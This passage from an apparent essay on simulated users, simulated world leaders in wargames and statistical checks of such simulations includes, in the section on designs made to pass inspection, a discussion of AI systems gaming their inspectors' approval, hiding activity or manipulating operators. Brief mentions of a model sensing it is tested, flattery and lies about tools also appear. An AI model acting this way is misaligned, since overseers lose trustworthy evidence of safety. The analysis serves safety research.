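The framework covers language models in general, but engineers could easily apply it to behaviour models. Using simulated users to help draft interview questions would be low risk, but letting their results automatically decide whether a medical alarm goes on sale would be high risk. A team that repeats the grading each time it uses a result for a new purpose could catch the 96% figure before it reached the release review.

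The grades can still be wrong. A tool whose suggestions need human approval is officially at level 1, but it operates at level 3 if reviewers approve all suggestions without checking them. The impact grade is also a prediction, as Boeing's "major" grade was. Otten and colleagues say their framework still needs validation and does not measure how mature an application is.

### Planners who helped to build the simulation

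Another safeguard is to involve the people who will use the predictions. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes how the researchers spent 16 months developing a simulation with a university's emergency planners. The planners doubted the usefulness of the first version, in which 100 simulated students discussed a lockdown online, because they could not compare it with real conversations. The team chose to simulate the annual graduation ceremony instead, because they could watch how people left the stadium.

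When the planners saw a version with 500 students, they pointed out omissions that interviews had not revealed. It lacked bottlenecks, volunteers to direct the crowd, and people with disabilities. The researchers then watched the real ceremony in May 2025 and found that more than half of those present were family or friends, whom the simulation had left out. The worst congestion formed where students went to find them. The final version had about 13,000 people. GPT-4.1 chose their actions and wrote their messages, while fixed rules governed how they moved.

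One planner said the simulated crowd took about 20 minutes to leave, as the real one had, and that this gave the team "some baseline trust". The planners then simulated storms and bomb threats. In the storm simulations, opening an extra exit cut the time it took 80% of people to leave by 23.0%, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The planners adopted new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different emergencies, and sent the extra exit for a feasibility review.

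Li and colleagues recommend starting with situations that planners can check and then extending the simulation to ones they can't. This is safer than starting with an emergency nobody has observed, but it can also lead to overreliance. Matching how people behave when a ceremony ends is weak evidence that the simulation can predict how they would behave in a bomb threat, because frightened people may act differently. The figure of 23.0% looks more precise than this evidence allows. The researchers had also redesigned the simulation after watching that same ceremony, so the match is less impressive than it seems, and predicting the next ceremony would be a fairer test.

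The planners' decisions were more cautious than one might expect given their trust in the simulation. They can easily reverse a change to training, and they did not open the new exit based on the simulation alone. Li and colleagues did not test whether any of the changes would make people safer in an emergency.

### Ignoring useful predictions

Giving a prediction too little weight is also costly. Suppose a team corrects its predictions for the optimiser's curse but uses a weight k, which may differ from the correct weight w. The average squared error of its estimates is then

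(1 − k)² · s(V)² + k² · s(e)²,

where s(V) is again the spread of the designs' true values and s(e) that of the prediction errors. If s(V) is 1 and s(e) is 0.5, ignoring the predictions (k = 0) gives an error of 1, while trusting them completely (k = 1) gives only 0.25. The best weight, 0.8, gives 0.20. If s(e) is 2 instead, complete trust gives an error of 4 and ignoring the predictions still gives 1. The best weight is then 0.2, with an error of 0.80. A team that has never measured its model's errors can't tell which mistake would cost it more.

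Psychologists call excessive distrust of computer predictions *algorithm aversion*. Students in the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues showed both this and overreliance. On the first question where GPT-4.5 disagreed with a student, before it had any track record, 16% of students kept a wrong answer although GPT-4.5 was right, and 57% gave up a correct answer for GPT-4.5's wrong one. Overreliance was the more common mistake, even though the students felt sure about these questions.

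Companies can ignore warnings from both people and models. OpenAI ignored its testers' unease, and a company that judged the replay of old conversations only by its average score would have dismissed the replay's correct warning about GPT-5.4's lies about tools.

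## How these errors could lead to catastrophe

Nobody has traced a catastrophe to an AI model of stakeholders. The 737 MAX crashes began with a wrong prediction about pilots, but people made that prediction. The case for expecting something worse, such as a war or the simultaneous failure of services that millions depend on, therefore rests on argument rather than precedent, and each scenario requires several things to go wrong together. Many organisations could make the same mistake because they test on the same few language models. Military planners who rely on such a model could misjudge an opponent in a crisis. An AI system that designs things could become so good at predicting what its inspectors will approve that their approval is only weak evidence that a design is safe.

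### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers guard against rare accidents by adding safeguards. If two safeguards each fail in 1% of uses and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 of uses, or once in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both. If p is the failure rate and β the share of failures with a common cause, the probability that both fail is about

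βp + [(1 − β)p]².

This comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or about once in 925 uses. The risk is almost eleven times as high, although neither safeguard has become less reliable. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness lowers the rate only to once in 1,000, compared with once in a million if all three were independent.

A wrong behaviour model can be a common cause of this kind. Suppose power companies, hospitals and water utilities all test their alarms on simulated operators who read every message to the end, while real operators skim when many alarms sound at once. If a cyberattack hit all three, their operators could misread the alarms in the same way, just when each service most needed the others. This would become a catastrophe only if the organisations used behaviour models with the same flaw, the flaw affected what people do in an emergency, the remaining safeguards missed it, and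 something triggered the failures at about the same time. Without a common trigger, the other organisations would probably learn about the flaw from the first accident.

Organisations can end up in this position even if each chooses sensibly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalising the problem, known as algorithmic monoculture. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to every decision-maker and still produce worse results overall than noisier evaluators whose errors are independent. Similarly, a company that buys the most accurate simulated users available has little reason to consider whether its competitors use them too.

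### How similar language models' errors are

Testing on several language models may not solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A team that combines the two best models may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

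Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another, as developers often do after a simulated conversation. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. In another test, 20 simulated firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if each firm had chosen applicants independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, since all the firms were filling the same job.

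How much monoculture researchers find depends heavily on what they compare the models with. If some questions are hard for everyone, models will fail on the same ones even if they have nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) added question difficulty to an analysis of the same data, and the excess agreement shrank greatly and sometimes turned slightly negative. This does not prove that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers. Excess agreement also vanished when Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, and reappeared as they added models from other companies.

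It makes little difference to safety whether two tests miss the same faults because they share a flaw or because those faults are hard for both to detect. Suppose a tenth of all faults are hard to detect, and each test misses 10% of these and none of the others. Each test then misses 1% of all faults. Even if their results on the hard faults are independent, both tests miss one in 1,000 of all faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), ten times the rate for fully independent tests. The behaviour of frightened people is probably hard for every language model to predict, because records of it are so sparse.

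In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about world events. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, which Spiro contrasts with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. But some correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. If 40% of events happen and two people guess the probabilities blindly and independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors will correlate at about 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show that the models reason alike. A more worrying result is that all three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, because averaging their forecasts can't remove an error they share.

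*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models' answers to open-ended requests were on average 71% to 82% similar in meaning. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request typically score 70% to 72% even when they express different ideas. Still, pairs of answers in the original study scored above 80% two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, which suggests some convergence. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river, but dozens of rarer comparisons also appeared, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied. If simulated users behave similarly, a team that tries several models will keep getting the same common reaction unless it asks for others.

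Other work emphasises differences between models. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that even leading models disagree widely and suggests that each may have its own systematic biases. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) notes that many studies found significant differences between models used to simulate people.

None of this research measures whether different models make the same mistakes about people in an emergency. The closest evidence is the customer-service experiment described earlier, in which most of the language models that played customers made the agent look too successful. A company that tested its agent with three of them could easily have found that it looked ready for release with all three, even though the results with human customers didn't support releasing it.

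### Wrong predictions about an opponent

Even without a monoculture, one mistaken forecast could do enormous harm if it influenced a decision about war. *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that the CIA has already built a tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, announced a centre for wargames, exercises in which players make the decisions in an imagined conflict. AI agents there can play enemy leaders, and the laboratory hopes to run hundreds of games in a few days.

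Such tools have a practical advantage. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* points out that a general can rarely spare a day for a game and that Russians with government connections are even harder to recruit. Johns Hopkins APL says its centre will amplify expert judgement, not replace it. Neither the laboratory nor The Star reports a decision based on a simulated leader.

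In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models can stand in for national-security experts. They had 214 experts, in 48 teams, advise the US president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats. The teams first set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned what to do after learning that it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. In separate games, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams, including their discussions.

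The experts could choose among 21 actions over the two rounds. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from them in how often it chose 16 of these actions, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. In the first round, every model was more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But after a de-escalatory first round, GPT-4o's teams acted aggressively in the second round 86% of the time, compared with 65% for the experts. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of these was to avoid escalation.

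Lamparth and colleagues also found that describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's simulated choices. An analyst can't use a model with this fault to predict how a particular leader will react. The three models are now old, and newer ones may play a character better. The experts were also playing a game, so even a perfect match with their choices would not show how a real government would behave.

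Later experiments use newer models but mostly lack human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing states through 21 nuclear crises. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which all five models were also prone to sudden escalation. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation.

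Payne also asked each model to forecast its opponent's next action. The forecasts were fairly accurate until a deadline approached. GPT-5.2 was restrained in most games without a deadline, but it used nuclear weapons in every game that had one. In one game with a deadline, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended not to carry out its threats, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's rule for random accidents then turned into all-out nuclear war. The models were predicting each other, so the result is weak evidence of how well they predict people. But it shows how a forecast based on an opponent's past restraint can fail when the opponent is about to lose.

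Recommendations also vary between models and between runs of the same model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers to states in 151 scenarios. In the 76 scenarios that concerned escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23% across models. Each model answered every prompt five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. An analyst who asked only once would not see this variation. The paper also cites research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, so a model's tendency to escalate is not fixed.

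The models differed from one another, which is evidence against a single shared error about nuclear war. However, seven of the eight recommended nuclear options more often when advising North Korea than when advising any other country. This pattern may accurately reflect North Korea's position, or it may be a stereotype learned from similar training texts. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show which. An agency that consulted several models might treat their agreement as confirmation even if it came from a shared stereotype.

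Suppose planners are considering a limited strike that they think is worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear retaliation is below 5%. A simulated opponent retaliates in 2% of games, but the true probability is 10%. The planners would order a strike that they would have rejected with an accurate forecast. An error in the other direction can be just as dangerous. If the simulated opponent is too aggressive, the planners may put their own forces on alert. The real opponent may take this for preparation to attack, which could help cause the war that the simulation predicted.

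For either error to start a war, leaders must give the forecast decisive weight, lack better evidence about the opponent, and take a step they can't reverse in time. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment rules out letting an AI make the decision, but the people who make it could still rely on a one-page summary of 300 simulated games.

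Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out a further weakness of wargames in which a language model is both player and referee. The same model determines what a leader attempts and what happens as a result. If it wrongly predicts that threats make opponents back down, for example, it will make threats as a player and rule as referee that they worked. Matlin argues that no such game should inform planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use is safe. Until such a case exists, Matlin would use wargames to find faults in AI advisers.

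### Designs made to pass inspection

A design process that can predict users can often predict inspectors as well. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that this could undermine the main check on powerful AI systems. The paper distinguishes what people would want on reflection from what they approve of with limited time and information. These can differ, and a system that learns from approval learns about both.

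Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI system that designs a transit network for a new city. Its developers are not sure it is safe, so they first test it on invented cities. The proposals look sensible and include arguments and supporting figures. If the system has no model of human judgement, a proposal that impresses the developers is decent evidence of a good design. If it has such a model, it may have designed the proposal to impress them rather than to provide good transport. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of *independent audits*, because the design and the inspection now depend on the same information. They compare it to a student who prepares by studying past tests. The higher the student's score, the less it shows about their knowledge of the subject.

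Suppose, for illustration, that half of all proposed designs are safe, and inspectors approve 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. Then 90% of approved designs are safe. If the system learns to make unsafe designs look good, so that inspectors approve 80% of them, only 53% of approved designs are safe. Approval then gives the city almost no evidence that a design is safe, even though the inspectors are as careful as before.

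A search that rewards approval will keep whatever wins approval, so this can happen without an intention to deceive. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that some of the problem would remain without a human model. If engineers repeatedly reject flawed designs and adjust the system, they will eventually select for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only between versions of the system.

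They also worry that a software bug could make a system pursue the opposite of its goal, which would do more harm if the goal concerned human preferences than if it concerned puzzles. A faulty system that knew how people make mistakes could also hide its activity or manipulate its operators more easily.

The engineer Eric Drexler took a more favourable view of the same ability in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He argued that predictive models of human approval and disapproval can help to align AI systems with people's goals. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services with limited tasks, which could draw on such models. For example, a transit planner told only to shorten journeys might remove the stop outside a hospital. Nobody can list every such objection in advance, but a model that predicts what residents would object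 to could flag the problem before anyone carried out the plan.

The prediction's usefulness depends largely on how the system uses it. Drexler's argument is strongest when the system treats predicted disapproval as a warning, and Kumar and Garrabrant's is strongest when the system optimises for predicted approval. But a warning can become a target if the system keeps submitting bad designs until the predictor fails to flag one. Drexler has to assume that the predictor remains accurate for unusual designs and that the search doesn't exploit its errors. The experiments with reward models suggest that strong optimisation does exploit such errors.

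Kumar and Garrabrant assume that human judgement is the only check, but a city that can measure journey times and count stranded passengers has evidence that does not depend on how a proposal looks. They also concede that avoiding human models is difficult, since nobody can design a good transit network without predicting how passengers will behave. A system also learns about its supervisors when they oversee it closely, so a strict ban on human models would rule out much of the oversight that makes AI safer. Developers of language models can hardly avoid human models, because text written by people contains information about both passengers and inspectors.

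A catastrophe by this route requires a system that predicts its inspectors well, a search that rewards their approval, no independent measure of quality, and a hidden flaw that does widespread damage before anyone can correct it. There is some evidence for the first two conditions. GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised that it might be in a test, and OpenAI's training on users' ratings helped produce flattery. Neither case involved a dangerous design made to look safe.

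### Human mistakes, extra safeguards and human trials

Human assumptions fail too, as Boeing's did. They can also cause many companies to make the same mistake, because engineers at different companies follow the same guidance. The risk of using a language model should therefore be compared with the risk of whatever the team would have used instead. Suppose 100 companies rely on their own engineers, and each company has an independent 2% chance of making a certain dangerous mistake. On average two companies make it, and the chance that all of them do is practically zero. If they all switch to the same language model, which has a 1% chance of making that mistake, the average falls to one company, but there is now a 1% chance that all 100 are wrong together. The switch would be an improvement for a product whose failures stay small and separate, but it could be worse for the electricity supply,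 where simultaneous failures can do far more harm than separate ones.

Human reviewers may also share the models' errors. Spiro found that the errors forecasters made before ChatGPT's release varied across topics in much the same way as the models' errors do now. This is weak evidence because it covers only five topics, but it makes sense that systems trained on human writing would inherit human biases. An expert who shares a model's bias will find the resulting mistakes plausible.

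Another objection is that catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail at once. This is a good reason to think catastrophe is unlikely in any single case, especially where one of the safeguards does not depend on people. If an automatic valve fails independently in one of 1,000 uses, adding it to the two linked safeguards lowers the rate at which they all fail together from once in 925 uses to once in 925,000. Crisis planning has few safeguards like this and relies mostly on other officials, who may have read the same forecast.

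Regulators can also demand trials with real people, who don't share a simulator's flaws. For alarms, medical devices and vehicles, this could remove much of the danger from monoculture if the trials include the emergencies that matter. Trials would help much less in foreign policy, because no outside regulator approves a government's crisis plans and the opposing leader can't be recruited as a participant. The best available substitute is a wargame with human experts, but these are hard to arrange, which is why planners turned to simulated ones.

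## Detecting failures before and after release

An error in a simulation matters only if it changes a decision, so the most useful check is whether the company would make the same decision if real people replaced the simulated ones.

### Checking the decision

To check a decision based on a simulation, a team writes down its decision rule before seeing any human results, has people do the same tasks with the same product, and applies the rule to both the simulated and human results. For example, the rule might be to release an assistant if at least 60% of users succeed. If the simulation predicts a 78% success rate, and 64% of 200 real users succeed, both results meet the threshold. But the 95% confidence interval for the human result is about 57% to 71%, so the true rate could still be below 60%, and the team needs to test more people to find out. If the threshold were 75%, the same 200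 people would be enough to show that the simulation had supported the wrong decision.

A company with many past decisions can also count how often the simulation would have led to the right decision, but it needs a baseline to compare that count with. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that the new version usually wins in published collections of A/B tests, because teams build versions they expect to win and curators like to show successes. A program that always picks the new version is therefore right about 75% to 85% of the time, yet it never catches a harmful change. Benomar and colleagues reported 75% to 80% accuracy for Amazon's simulations, which is hard to judge without knowing how often the new version won in their tests.

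*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) works out when a simulated A/B test can recover the human result. A company can learn from past tests how to convert simulated outcomes into human ones, so the two don't have to be equal. But the conversion works only if the simulated outcome captures every way the design affects people and its relationship to human outcomes stays the same in the new test. Suppose a new warning makes the phone vibrate, but the language model reads only the text. The vibration changes what people do without changing the simulated outcome, so a conversion learned from silent warnings can't account for it.

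The three Spotify researchers tried the method on old headline tests from the website Upworthy. In 417 of these tests, one headline was a question and the other was not. Question headlines lowered the click rate among real visitors by an average of 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini predicted a fall of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. Converting its predictions with flexible statistical models raised the predicted fall to between 0.072 and 0.079 points. Persson and colleagues say this closes the gap, meaning that chance could explain the remaining difference, but the converted figures are still only 62% to 68% of the real effect. The raw predictions did correctly show that questions attract fewer clicks on average.

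A conversion can pass every check on old designs and still fail on a new one, and only human results for the new design can reveal this. Persson and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation promises the greatest benefit. They suggest choosing the size of a human pilot study, n, to minimise

L(n) = c·n + N·ℓ·Pr(error > κ),

where c is the cost per participant, N the number of eventual users, ℓ the loss per user from a wrong release, and κ the smallest error that matters. For example, suppose a product will have a million users, a wrong release would cost $1 per user, and 400 participants at $50 each would cut the probability of a serious error from 20% to 5%. The pilot costs $20,000 and saves $150,000 on average.

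### Choosing people and situations

A random sample of users is mostly typical users, for whom the simulation is most likely to be right. Suppose a tenth of users belong to a group that the simulation may represent badly, such as older people who speak a minority dialect. A random sample of 200 would include about 20 of them. With a success rate near 64%, the standard error for the group would be about 11 percentage points, which is too large to detect most of the gaps described earlier.

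The team could instead recruit 100 people from this group and 100 others. If w(g) is a group's share of all users and p(g) its success rate in the trial, the overall rate is

p = Σ w(g) · p(g).

The standard error for the small group falls to about 5 points, while the overall rate's standard error rises from 3.4 to about 4.3. This is usually worthwhile for a safety decision, because the average can look fine while one group is in danger. A team can use past trials to choose which groups to recruit in larger numbers. Without past trials, it can start with people who rarely appear in the model's training text and people whom a failure would hurt most.

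The team also has to choose hard situations to test. It should not rely on the simulation to find them, because the most dangerous errors are in tasks that simulated users complete easily and real users don't. Complaints and records of near misses are better sources, as are tasks that involve interruptions or several alarms at once. The team should still choose some tasks at random, since nobody can list every difficulty in advance.

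Tests need realistic situations as well as real participants. Boeing's simulator tests were unrealistic because they left out the alarms. Where possible, participants should also use the product for their own purposes rather than play a role from an instruction sheet.

### Damaging simulated users on purpose

Trials with people are expensive, so developers also use automatic measures of how realistic their simulated users are. A high score is reassuring only if a bad simulated user would have scored lower. In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues from UCLA and the AI evaluation company Arena tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They damaged simulated users in ten known ways and checked whether existing measures detected the damage.

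They started from real sessions in which people worked with AI agents on things like apps, games and logos. A program summarised each person's goal, requirements and manner in a profile. A language model then played that person with a new agent, and could see the files the agent produced. For each session, the researchers compared a normal replay with one in which they had changed the simulated user in one of these ways:

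| Damage | What the simulated user did |
|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excused one agent's mistakes and praised its work more warmly |
| Lasting dissatisfaction | Stayed critical even when the new agent met the requirements |
| Approval of broken work | Accepted results with errors or missing parts |
| Early stop | Left before there was time to inspect and correct the work |
| Front-loading | Stated requirements at the start that would normally emerge later |
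| Wrong goal | Pursued a plausible but different goal |
| Lost requirements | Dropped firm requirements that were not in the opening message |
| Changed style | Wrote in a contrasting manner |
| Technical help | Diagnosed faults and suggested fixes for the agent |
| Changed language | Switched to another language after the opening message |

A set of measures counted as detecting damage if at least one measure gave the damaged replays reliably lower scores. The sets from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, a test of coding agents, each detected six kinds of damage, and the set from VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users, detected five. The index from the earlier customer-service study with 451 people detected none. It compares whole groups of conversations and was made for shorter tasks, so this result doesn't show that it is useless for customer service.

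All four sets of measures missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. A company that compares its product with a competitor's could therefore use a biased simulated user without these measures revealing the bias. When the simulated user approved broken work in every replay in a group, VISTA's best measure scored that group higher than the normal one about 99% of the time. A developer who used that measure to select realistic simulated users would have selected the ones that approve faulty products.

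### A three-level alternative

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose measuring simulated users at three levels. They first check whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users. A language model labels each reaction. An agent gains a point when a user accepts its work or ends the session, and loses one when a user corrects or rejects the work.

The next level compares simulated and real users as groups. It covers what they do at each turn, how much they write, how they react to errors, and how much of the important information comes from them rather than the agent. The last level compares each replay with the person it represents, to check whether the simulated user kept that person's goal, requirements and manner.

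The new measures detected all ten kinds of damage, but the researchers designed them after seeing what the older measures had missed, and some detections were weak. At the level of single sessions, for example, the best measure for detecting an early stop scored the normal replay higher only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The ranking measure detected favouritism with a drop of 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, while SimulatorArena's measure dropped by 0.03, which was too uncertain to count as a detection.

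The new measures are also poor at detecting a few bad simulated users among many good ones. When a tenth of the replays showed favouritism, the ranking measure scored 0.55 at telling damaged groups from normal ones, where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.84 when half the replays were damaged and 0.99 when all were. At the group level, simulated users that stopped early even looked more realistic, because the normal simulated users talked for longer than real people. SWE-Together's measures detected this fault easily, so a developer has reason to use more than one set of measures.

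Some details of the scoring are also lenient. To measure reactions to errors, the researchers calculate how much more often users respond negatively after an error than at other times. If this difference is D(real) for people and D(sim) for simulated users, the score is

100 · (1 − |D(sim) − D(real)| / 2).

Suppose people react negatively 30 percentage points more often after an error. A simulated user whose reactions don't change after an error would still score 85.

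The researchers then used 351 real sessions to compare six simulated users. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on the three levels, so a low score on any one level reduces it sharply.

| Simulated user | Ranking of agents | Similarity as a group | Similarity to the individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 with a profile | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
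| Terra with a profile | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Luna with a profile | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

The most realistic simulated user was not the best at ranking agents. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and the reported rank correlations imply that SimulatorArena ordered about 30 of them correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 about 26. A company choosing between products should give the ranking column more weight than the overall score. The real ranking is uncertain, because the same language model labelled both the real and the simulated reactions and could have made the same mistakes in both.

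A simulated user can hide a difference between products, as happened in one case where the replays were undamaged. A real person had asked for a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner. In the replays, the simulated user called the results from two agents "perfect", although one agent had delivered both image files and the other had delivered only text prompts for making the images elsewhere.

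### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

A company that has run a large simulation and a small human trial can combine them. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the people to measure the simulation's error and then subtracts that error from the large simulated result:

estimate = average prediction for all simulated users + average of (real result − prediction) for the people in the trial.

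Suppose a company simulates 10,000 users and 78% of them succeed. It then recruits 200 real users at random and simulates each of them too. The simulation predicts that 77% of the 200 will succeed, but only 64% do. Because the prediction was 13 points too high for these users, the company subtracts 13 points from the original 78% and estimates that 65% of real users will succeed.

How much the simulation adds to the human trial depends on whether it predicts *which* people will succeed. Let s(Y) be the standard deviation of the real results and s(F) that of the predictions, which are 0.48 and 0.42 here if each prediction is simply a success or a failure. If ρ is the correlation between predictions and results and n the number of people in the trial, the standard error is roughly

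√{[s(Y)² + s(F)² − 2ρ · s(Y) · s(F)] / n}.

With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the 200 people alone. The 95% interval then runs from just over 60% to 70%, which is barely enough to settle the release decision with the 60% limit. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 3.8 points, so adding the simulation makes the estimate less precise. In this example, the simulation improves precision only if the correlation is above about 0.44.

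A refined version called PPI++ avoids most of this loss by giving weak predictions less weight. With the best weight, the standard errors would be about 2.4 and 3.2 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of people needed falls by about R², the share of the variation in results that the predictions explain. For a simple average, R² is the square of the correlation between predictions and results, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of people needed, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%.

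A correlation of 0.7 is optimistic. If the simulation predicts that 77% of users will succeed and 64% do, the correlation can't exceed about 0.73, and it reaches that only if the simulation predicts success for everyone who succeeded. In the earlier study of people who put exam questions to a chatbot, the correlation between untrained simulated users' success rates on individual questions and people's success rates was only about 0.4. The correlation for individual users would probably be even lower, because single attempts are harder to predict than averages.

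The method also relies on the 200 people being a random sample of future users. If they are all keen volunteers, the estimate applies only to people like them. If the company has deliberately recruited more people from some groups, it has to weight the results to match each group's share of future users. Correcting the average doesn't correct the result for each group, because an overall error of 13 points could be an error of 10 points for 90% of users and 40 points for the other 10%.

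*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) extends the method to more complicated patterns of error and reports improvements on four real datasets. It also uses simulations that predict only a direction, such as "version A will do better". Researchers can then make a test more sensitive to effects in that direction, so it needs fewer participants if the prediction is right and more if it is wrong. This does not make false positives more likely.

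Before running a simulation, a team may want to know how much human data it could replace. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines a language model's *equivalent sample size* as the amount of human data an ordinary statistical model needs to predict as well as the language model does. If data from 50 people is enough for a task, a company that can easily survey 500 has little reason to simulate users for it.

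### Trials without a failure

None of these methods helps much with rare failures, because a small human trial will probably contain none to correct for. If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the *rule of three*. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 uses, a company needs 3,000 trials without a single failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 4,700 trials in total.

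The FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly to the 737 MAX's fault. To show this, about 300 pilots would have to face the full emergency without warning and all respond correctly. If 20 pilots were tested and none failed, that would only rule out failure rates above about 14%.

The trials also have to be independent and realistic. Thirty people who each do a task 100 times provide less evidence than 3,000 people who each do it once, especially if the task involves surprise, which wears off with repetition. If simulated users succeed in 3,000 trials, that shows only that the simulation rarely fails. Running a million more would measure the simulation's failure rate more precisely but add no evidence about people.

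Staging emergencies can reduce the number of trials needed to show that a product is safe enough. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in 10,000 uses and the company can accept one accident in a million uses. It could observe three million ordinary uses without an accident, or it could stage the fault and show that fewer than 1% of people respond wrongly, which takes 300 trials with no wrong responses. The second approach depends on an accurate estimate of how often the fault occurs and on how realistic the staged version is. When people can't safely experience the emergency even in a simulator, an automatic safeguard that works whatever they do is often the better choice.

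### Forecasts and staged release

After release, real users' behaviour tests the model every day, but a company learns from this only if it has recorded what it expected. Without a record, people can easily convince themselves they foresaw the result. A useful forecast includes a range, a date and a consequence. For instance, a company might predict that operators will answer 76% to 84% of alarms in the first three months, and commit to stopping the rollout if they answer fewer. OpenAI registered forecasts in this way before it released GPT-5.4.

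*The Judge Knows When It Knows* describes a six-week project whose developers fixed their hypotheses, predictions and conditions for success before comparing a language model's choices with real A/B tests. Most results were negative. One way of using the model passed, but a further test of it was inconclusive. A company that reported only the success would have given customers a much more favourable impression of the model.

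A staged release limits how many people a wrong forecast can hurt. Suppose a company expects a million users and releases its product to 10,000 of them first. If one user in 1,000 makes a dangerous mistake, about ten of the 10,000 will do so, and the company can stop the release. If the rate is one in 100,000, there is only a 10% chance that the first stage will reveal the mistake. Even if the first stage had 100,000 users, the chance would be only 63%.

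Volunteers tend to be more skilled and patient than other users, so the company should choose the first users at random and add people from the groups it is worried about. Leaving some users on the old version for a while also helps. If users of both versions start ignoring warnings in December, the new design is probably not the cause.

A small early release stage can't reveal problems that depend on how many people use the product. A navigation app that sends everyone down the same road, for example, might work well when only 1% of drivers use it. People also need time to adapt, so a company that moves from 1% to 100% of users in a week will mostly have measured first impressions.

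### Overrides, ignored alarms and drift

Products can record behaviour that contradicts their designers' assumptions. If the designers assumed that people would respond to an alarm or trust an automatic action, the company should count how often people ignore the alarm or override the action. It should also record the total number of alarms and automatic actions, because 50 ignored alarms out of 60 are much stronger evidence against the assumption than 50 out of 5,000.

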